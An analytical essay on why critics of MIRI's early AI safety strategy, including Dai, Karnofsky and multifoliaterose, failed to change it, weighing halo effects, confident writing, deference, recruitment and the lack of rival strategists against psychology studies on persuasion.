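By 2016 it could have been foreseen that agent foundations would be a poor main bet, because Open Philanthropy's advisers had identified the conditions under which the work would be least useful. This was harder to see in 2013, when nobody had good evidence of how far deep learning would get with so little theory. Dai came close to seeing it that August, when he told Christiano that safety research is hard to do ahead of time because it depends on how the AI works. But he was criticising Christiano's hopes for a gradual solution, and does not seem to have applied the same argument to MIRI's mathematics. By 2017 MIRI had better evidence about deep learning, but it still began its search for an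 alternative.

Hibbard foresaw that leaving out politics was a mistake, and he was right that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful machines. Nobody can say whether a campaign in 2003 would have achieved anything. Following Dai's advice to plan for intelligence amplification would have taken the institute little effort, so neglecting it was also a foreseeable error, but there is no good evidence that choosing amplification over Friendly AI would have led to a better result.

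The drawbacks of closed research were also foreseeable, and MIRI itself listed several. Outsiders could not have foreseen the programme's failure, because MIRI had published too little about it. Steiner's doubt about transparent programs may have been correct, but in 2018 it was an informed guess.

Two of the bets do not yet count as errors. Karnofsky was wrong to expect advanced AI to remain a tool. The focus on takeover may have been too narrow, but nobody knows which danger will be the worst.

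The risk that warnings would help start a race was foreseeable but not clearly stated. There was a famous precedent in the physicists who feared a German atomic bomb and helped persuade the United States to build one. By 2013, three years after DeepMind was founded, people were at least discussing the trade-off. Christiano suggested comparing how much an activity sped up serious work on safety with how much it sped up AI. He would tentatively accept a ratio of two to one and thought ten to one would be a clear gain. He had once been content with 1.1 to one, until Shulman talked him out of it.

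## Why the objections did not prevail

Shulman changed Christiano's mind about a ratio, but no critic seems to have persuaded the institute to abandon one of its larger bets before events led it to do so. The critics had an audience, since they mostly published where the institute's staff read and wrote. When Dai asked in 2025 why so few people had agreed with him, he suggested a halo effect or the confidence of Yudkowsky's writing. Other possible causes are deference by newcomers, salaries, the kind of people the community attracted, and the lack of a rival leader. People may also have weighed the objections and found them weaker than they look now.

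| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Halo effect | Readers who trust Yudkowsky's plans because they admire his essays on reasoning |
| Confident writing | Readers who accept his flat assertions, treat his hedged ones as open, and check little |
| Deference by newcomers | People who hold his conclusions mainly because he holds them |
| Employment | Staff who dissent less than outsiders, or only later |
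| Shared selection | Members who preferred technical work before they heard the arguments |
| No rival strategist | Critics of the plan, but nobody running a different one |
| Honest disagreement | Detailed replies, and people who give way on some points |

### How the institute treated its critics

In 2010 a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose criticised the institute and the impression Yudkowsky made on outsiders, then published a list of mistakes in how they had argued their own case. One reader complained that the list left out the main mistake, the conclusion. This reader wanted rough figures for how much a dollar given to the institute changed the chances of Friendly AI and of human extinction, and for what else the dollar could do. Multifoliaterose had once given a very low estimate of Yudkowsky's chances, which several people ridiculed, and wanted to learn more before giving another.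 The reader concluded that multifoliaterose could not speak credibly on the subject.

Others defended the user's good faith and objected to the reader's tone. One argued that nobody could estimate such figures even to within ten orders of magnitude, and that a donor only needed to know whether a dollar did more good at the institute or elsewhere. The reader then admitted to testing whether the user's change of heart was sincere, which had only put the user on the defensive. The reader had also set a high standard for a critic. Three years later, Yudkowsky said he did not know how to estimate his own chance of success.

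Karnofsky got a very different reception in May 2012. Besides his arguments about AI, he gave reasons to doubt the institute as an organisation. It had passed up chances to test itself by doing something outsiders would find impressive. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He also thought its staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people, which could lead them to blame disagreement on others' poor reasoning when they should have re-examined their own arguments.

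Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, agreed with much of this. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he listed improvements since September 2011, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a donor database and several people checking the bank accounts. He said the list showed only that the institute was reaching a "basic" level of organisational function.

Yudkowsky commented that these improvements could not have happened without more funding, and Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He said many of them cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that the institute had never asked them for advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which is close to what Karnofsky had alleged. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to blame everything on money. He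 said he had known he could not run the organisation, and the funding had kept it going until it found somebody who could.

The institute also wrote two formal replies. Yudkowsky answered the argument about tool AI in June, Muehlhauser answered the criticisms of the institute in July, and Karnofsky responded to both. The institute had clearly heard him, but its management had begun changing before he published, and it kept its plan for AI. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were still arguing about that plan 17 months later.

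Several things could explain why Karnofsky fared better than multifoliaterose. He helped run a charity evaluator whose opinion mattered to donors. He had shown Muehlhauser a draft, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. The institute also had a new director who wanted to reform it. His better reception therefore does not show that LessWrong had become more open to criticism in general.

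Dai had a good reputation on LessWrong but no money to give or withhold. In August 2013 he asked why people at MIRI so often ignored his criticisms of their strategy. A staff member answered that explaining strategic choices takes an enormous amount of time, and gave the example that Bostrom would need about two and a half years to set out just the basics of AI risk in a book. Dai thought this was a fair reason to ignore ill-informed critics but not to ignore him, since he shared most of MIRI's assumptions and kept each post to one or two disagreements.

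Another participant agreed that Dai had found a real problem but had stayed silent. This person thought that more discussion would not help and that MIRI would have to try several strategies to see which looked promising. After Dai complained, the staff member offered to answer more of his posts, and Yudkowsky joined the discussion. Dai said he was satisfied with this response.

Lack of time is a believable reason for an organisation with five full-time staff to leave objections unanswered, but readers could not tell whether the institute had an answer to a given objection or had never got round to working one out.

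### Admiration for the Sequences

The classic experiment on the halo effect shows how far an overall impression can change people's judgement of things they can see for themselves. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because "you can't trust them to do the reading".

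The students who saw the warm version liked him much more, rating him 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 from those who saw the cold version. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but hardly anyone in the cold group did. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference must have come from what the others had heard him say.

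The students did not notice what had happened. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most thought it had not. They asked another 56 whether their other ratings had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

If readers mistook Yudkowsky's skill at explaining for skill at choosing a strategy, as Dai suggested, that would be a halo effect of this kind. Similarly, Karnofsky thought in 2012 that some fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality simply because his writing seemed clever. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little in them. But he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than enjoyable essays about basketball would show that their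 author could play.

In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, one admirer, Benson-Tilsen, argued that explaining the strategic background well is "strong evidence of actually being good at strategy". This is reasonable up to a point, because the two skills probably go together. Suppose their correlation is 0.5, both are normally distributed, and a writer is three standard deviations above average at explaining, or better than about 99.9 per cent of people. The best guess is then that the writer is 1.5 standard deviations above average at strategy, or better than about 93 per cent. That would justify trusting the writer on strategy more than most people, but assuming the writer was equally exceptional at both skills would be the halo error.

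Yudkowsky had warned his readers about the halo effect in late 2007. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that if someone seems very intelligent and also honest, kind and serene, we should suspect that some of these impressions are influencing the others. The subtitle of a 1981 follow-up to the Michigan experiment, *Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, suggests that the warning may not have protected anyone.

People who admired Yudkowsky could still disagree with him. Karnofsky enjoyed the Sequences but rejected the plan, and Dai and Christiano opposed parts of it while contributing to the institute's research. If there was a halo effect, it mattered most for readers who had not studied the strategy themselves.

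### Confident writing

Psychologists have also tested whether confidence persuades people by itself. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning stocks he thought 70 per cent likely to rise did so about 70 per cent of the time. The other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

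*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001) describes an early version of this work. The advisers judged 24 stocks and were right equally often, but two-thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one, and most thought he knew more.

Confidence can make people less credible when others see their mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society described a case involving two witnesses to a car accident. People at first believed the confident witness more, but they found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

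Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) reconciled the two results in *Cheap talk and credibility*. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95 per cent or about 30 per cent confident. Participants learned the correct weight after each of the first five guesses. When the adviser was wrong each time, participants gave the confident adviser an average credibility score of 2.23 and the unconfident adviser 2.84. Confidence helped when the adviser was right, with the confident adviser scoring 4.00 and the unconfident adviser 3.67.

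In a second study, with 377 people, some participants never found out whether the adviser was right. They moved their estimates about 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, but only 60 per cent towards an unconfident one's, whether or not the advice was correct. Sah and colleagues also found that confidence discouraged people from checking. When other participants could pay a small fee to learn how accurate the adviser had been, 53 per cent of those with an unconfident adviser paid at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident one.

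Yudkowsky's readers were mostly in the position of the participants who never learned the answer. Nobody could test a forecast about superhuman AI in 2008, and checking the reasoning behind it took far more effort than buying feedback on a photograph. But the readers could study his arguments and other people's criticisms, while the participants had little more than a number. Confidence may also impress some audiences less. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, and a site about rationality presumably attracted many reflective thinkers.

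His confidence also varied by subject. He tended to be most definite about how minds must work. Discussing an AI that would only answer questions, he wrote without qualification that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", in a passage that Karnofsky quotes. He also called metaethics solved. But he was tentative about whether Friendly AI was a better choice than enhancing humans, and frank about his failings as a manager.

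If his confident wording had been the main reason the objections failed, readers should have treated the questions he left open as open. Yet very few people took up human enhancement, even though he had said he might switch to it himself. Readers seem to have been influenced more by what he chose to work on than by how strongly he defended it. This comparison rests on a handful of passages, and a proper test would compare many more with readers' responses.

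The experiments on witnesses suggest that his reputation should have suffered once some of his predictions failed. That has happened to some extent, as Garfinkel's review shows, but in 2025 Benson-Tilsen still considered him the best strategist. People can only trust an adviser less for errors they notice and attribute to him. Several of his largest forecasts, including a fast takeoff, also remain unresolved.

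### Deference and salaries

The clearest first-hand evidence of deference comes from Benson-Tilsen, who admits that he worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did. He argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that if he had said so at the time, listeners could have examined Yudkowsky's reasons instead of hearing what sounded like one more independent judgement.

A majority opinion can be less reliable when researchers copy one another. Suppose 21 researchers each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a strategy correctly. If they judge it independently, the majority will be right about 83 per cent of the time. If 20 of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, but an outsider who doesn't know about the copying will still count 21 opinions.

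Karnofsky, one of the critics, also deferred to the institute's supporters for a long time. He had thought from the start that the institute's argument skipped important steps, but he assumed that its supporters understood the subject better than he did, and some of them had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. He gave the objections more weight only after many discussions, including some with people outside the institute whom he considered well informed.

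Although some people encouraged deference, Benson-Tilsen told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer and to become experts themselves on the important questions. That he had to tell so many suggests the habit was common.

Interviews with others in the field suggest the same. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine criticised its reliance on abstract theoretical arguments, eight thought it too insular, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people deferred without realising it, and Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of a few leaders.

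The counts can't be treated as a poll, because McLean chose people partly for their variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and counted only those who raised a point themselves. The other 13 may have agreed that deference was a problem. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticisms of it. The interviews took place after ChatGPT's release, when everyone knew how some of the early bets had gone, so they are good evidence of what experienced people now regret but weaker evidence of why anyone held a view in 2008 or 2013. Benson-Tilsen's statement about his own motives is stronger evidence than a suspicion about somebody else's, though people can misjudge their own motives, as the students in Michigan did.

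Pay seems to have made less difference. Benson-Tilsen believed his salary obliged him to think for himself, and Muehlhauser was willing to contradict Yudkowsky on a public website. Shulman, whom the institute also paid, publicly doubted that so much depended on the institute.

Employment at the institute may have delayed some criticism. Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong in May 2012 that when he had begun as an intern a year earlier, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, and that others at the institute had felt the same. He wrote this only after he thought the problems were on their way to being fixed. But employment cannot explain why LessWrong readers supported the plan, since few of them ever worked for the institute.

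### Who joined, and who else could lead

The institute recruited largely from people who already liked Yudkowsky's essays, many of them programmers and mathematicians. These recruits might have preferred a technical plan to a political campaign regardless of the arguments. Holly Elmore, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, accused the community of persuading itself that the best way to save the world was the work its members found fun. Another, Jamie Bernardi, blamed the community's neglect of policy partly on a general mistrust of governments.

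A LessWrong commenter on these interviews interpreted the same facts more charitably. The commenter thought the early members had so little talent for politics that they would probably have failed at it and might have done harm, which would make their preference for technical work a sensible judgement about their own abilities. But that judgement would not have prevented the institute from hiring people with different abilities. Karnofsky had complained that it was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, looking for people who shared its assumptions.

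Transformer's more recent article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar pattern in the wider field. It reports that funders and researchers often share offices, friends and homes in a few cities, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a new research team, explained that recruiters need to do much less vetting of people they already know. Transformer is itself part of this network, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

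The conditions of 2025 are only a rough guide to 2004 or 2013, when the institute was poor and had few candidates to choose from. Academics and the community had also excluded each other equally. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Members who mainly heard outsiders dismiss the whole subject as silly had less reason to listen to the few who accepted the danger but criticised the plan.

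Those few critics did not offer an alternative to the institute. Dai wrote posts but did not start an organisation, and Hanson doubted much of the case for worrying about AI. Karnofsky knew the most about charities, but he did not name another group to support. He advised donors who cared about human survival to put their money into a fund reserved for that cause until some group deserved it. Researchers at Oxford were studying the same risks, but no organisation was campaigning against superhuman AI or running a serious programme to enhance human intelligence.

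In 2025 a commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* tried to name better strategists than Yudkowsky. The list included Tallinn, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy on technology. Benson-Tilsen replied that the first three were good but well below Yudkowsky at thinking about the danger from AGI. Habryka thought that Gill had not grasped how much AGI would change the world.

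The commenter counted rivals partly by their influence on policy, while Benson-Tilsen counted them by their ideas. Neither kind of rival was available early on. Russell, for example, did not found his AI safety research centre until 2016. A supporter persuaded by Dai in 2011 could have stopped donating to the institute, but there was no organisation pursuing Dai's plan that could have received the money instead.

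### Honest disagreement

Some people considered the objections carefully and were not convinced. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued with Karnofsky at length in 2012 and 2013, and Christiano disagreed with both Yudkowsky and Dai. Byrnes, who was not involved at the time, still thought in 2025 that the case for the old plan was worth defending. They may have been wrong, but they were not simply repeating Yudkowsky's opinion.

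Theoretical research also looked more reasonable then than it does now. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended it in *Big Picture AI Safety*, arguing that researchers had nothing suitable to experiment on because capable, general AI models did not yet exist. He thinks the best work is now all empirical. His argument is a good defence of theory before about 2018, though researchers could have tested some safety ideas on narrower systems, such as programs that play Go.

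Honest disagreement better explains why inconclusive objections failed than why strong ones did. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a political campaign in 2003 would have worked. It is harder to see how they could have dismissed the objection that a careful team would lose a race to a careless one, and neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky had a real answer to it. Something besides the quality of the replies must have sustained support for the plan.

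The objections probably failed to prevail partly because there was no alternative. People who care about a goal rarely abandon a plan because of its faults when nobody is acting on a better one. This explanation also fits the timing, since Open Philanthropy began to spread its money among other approaches once researchers were pursuing them. But money, deep learning and new researchers all arrived in the same few years, so the timing is not enough to determine which of them mattered most.

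### Causes that are hard to separate

Deference certainly happened, because people have admitted to it, but its cause is much less clear. A newcomer who admired the Sequences, found the confident tone reassuring and had no time to check the argument would have behaved the same way whichever of these mattered most. Nisbett and Wilson could separate a person's manner from his accent by filming the same man twice, but nobody can rerun LessWrong with a less gifted or more hesitant explainer.

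The closest thing to such an experiment is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made a similar case for the danger in much more cautious language. It persuaded many people, and McLean's respondents named both Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the thinkers whom others follow too readily. So a writer did not need confident prose to persuade people or attract deference. But Bostrom's position as an Oxford professor may also have made readers trust him more, and his book argued that the danger was real, not that people should support MIRI's plan.

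The influence of Yudkowsky's essays is hard to separate from the tastes of the people who chose to read them. Someone who already loved mathematics and distrusted politics would probably have liked both the essays and the plan. Asking these people today what convinced them would not settle this, because they may not know. Letters and job applications from before 2013 would be more useful, especially any in which a recruit explained why they thought the institute's plan was better than Dai's or said they had never compared the two.
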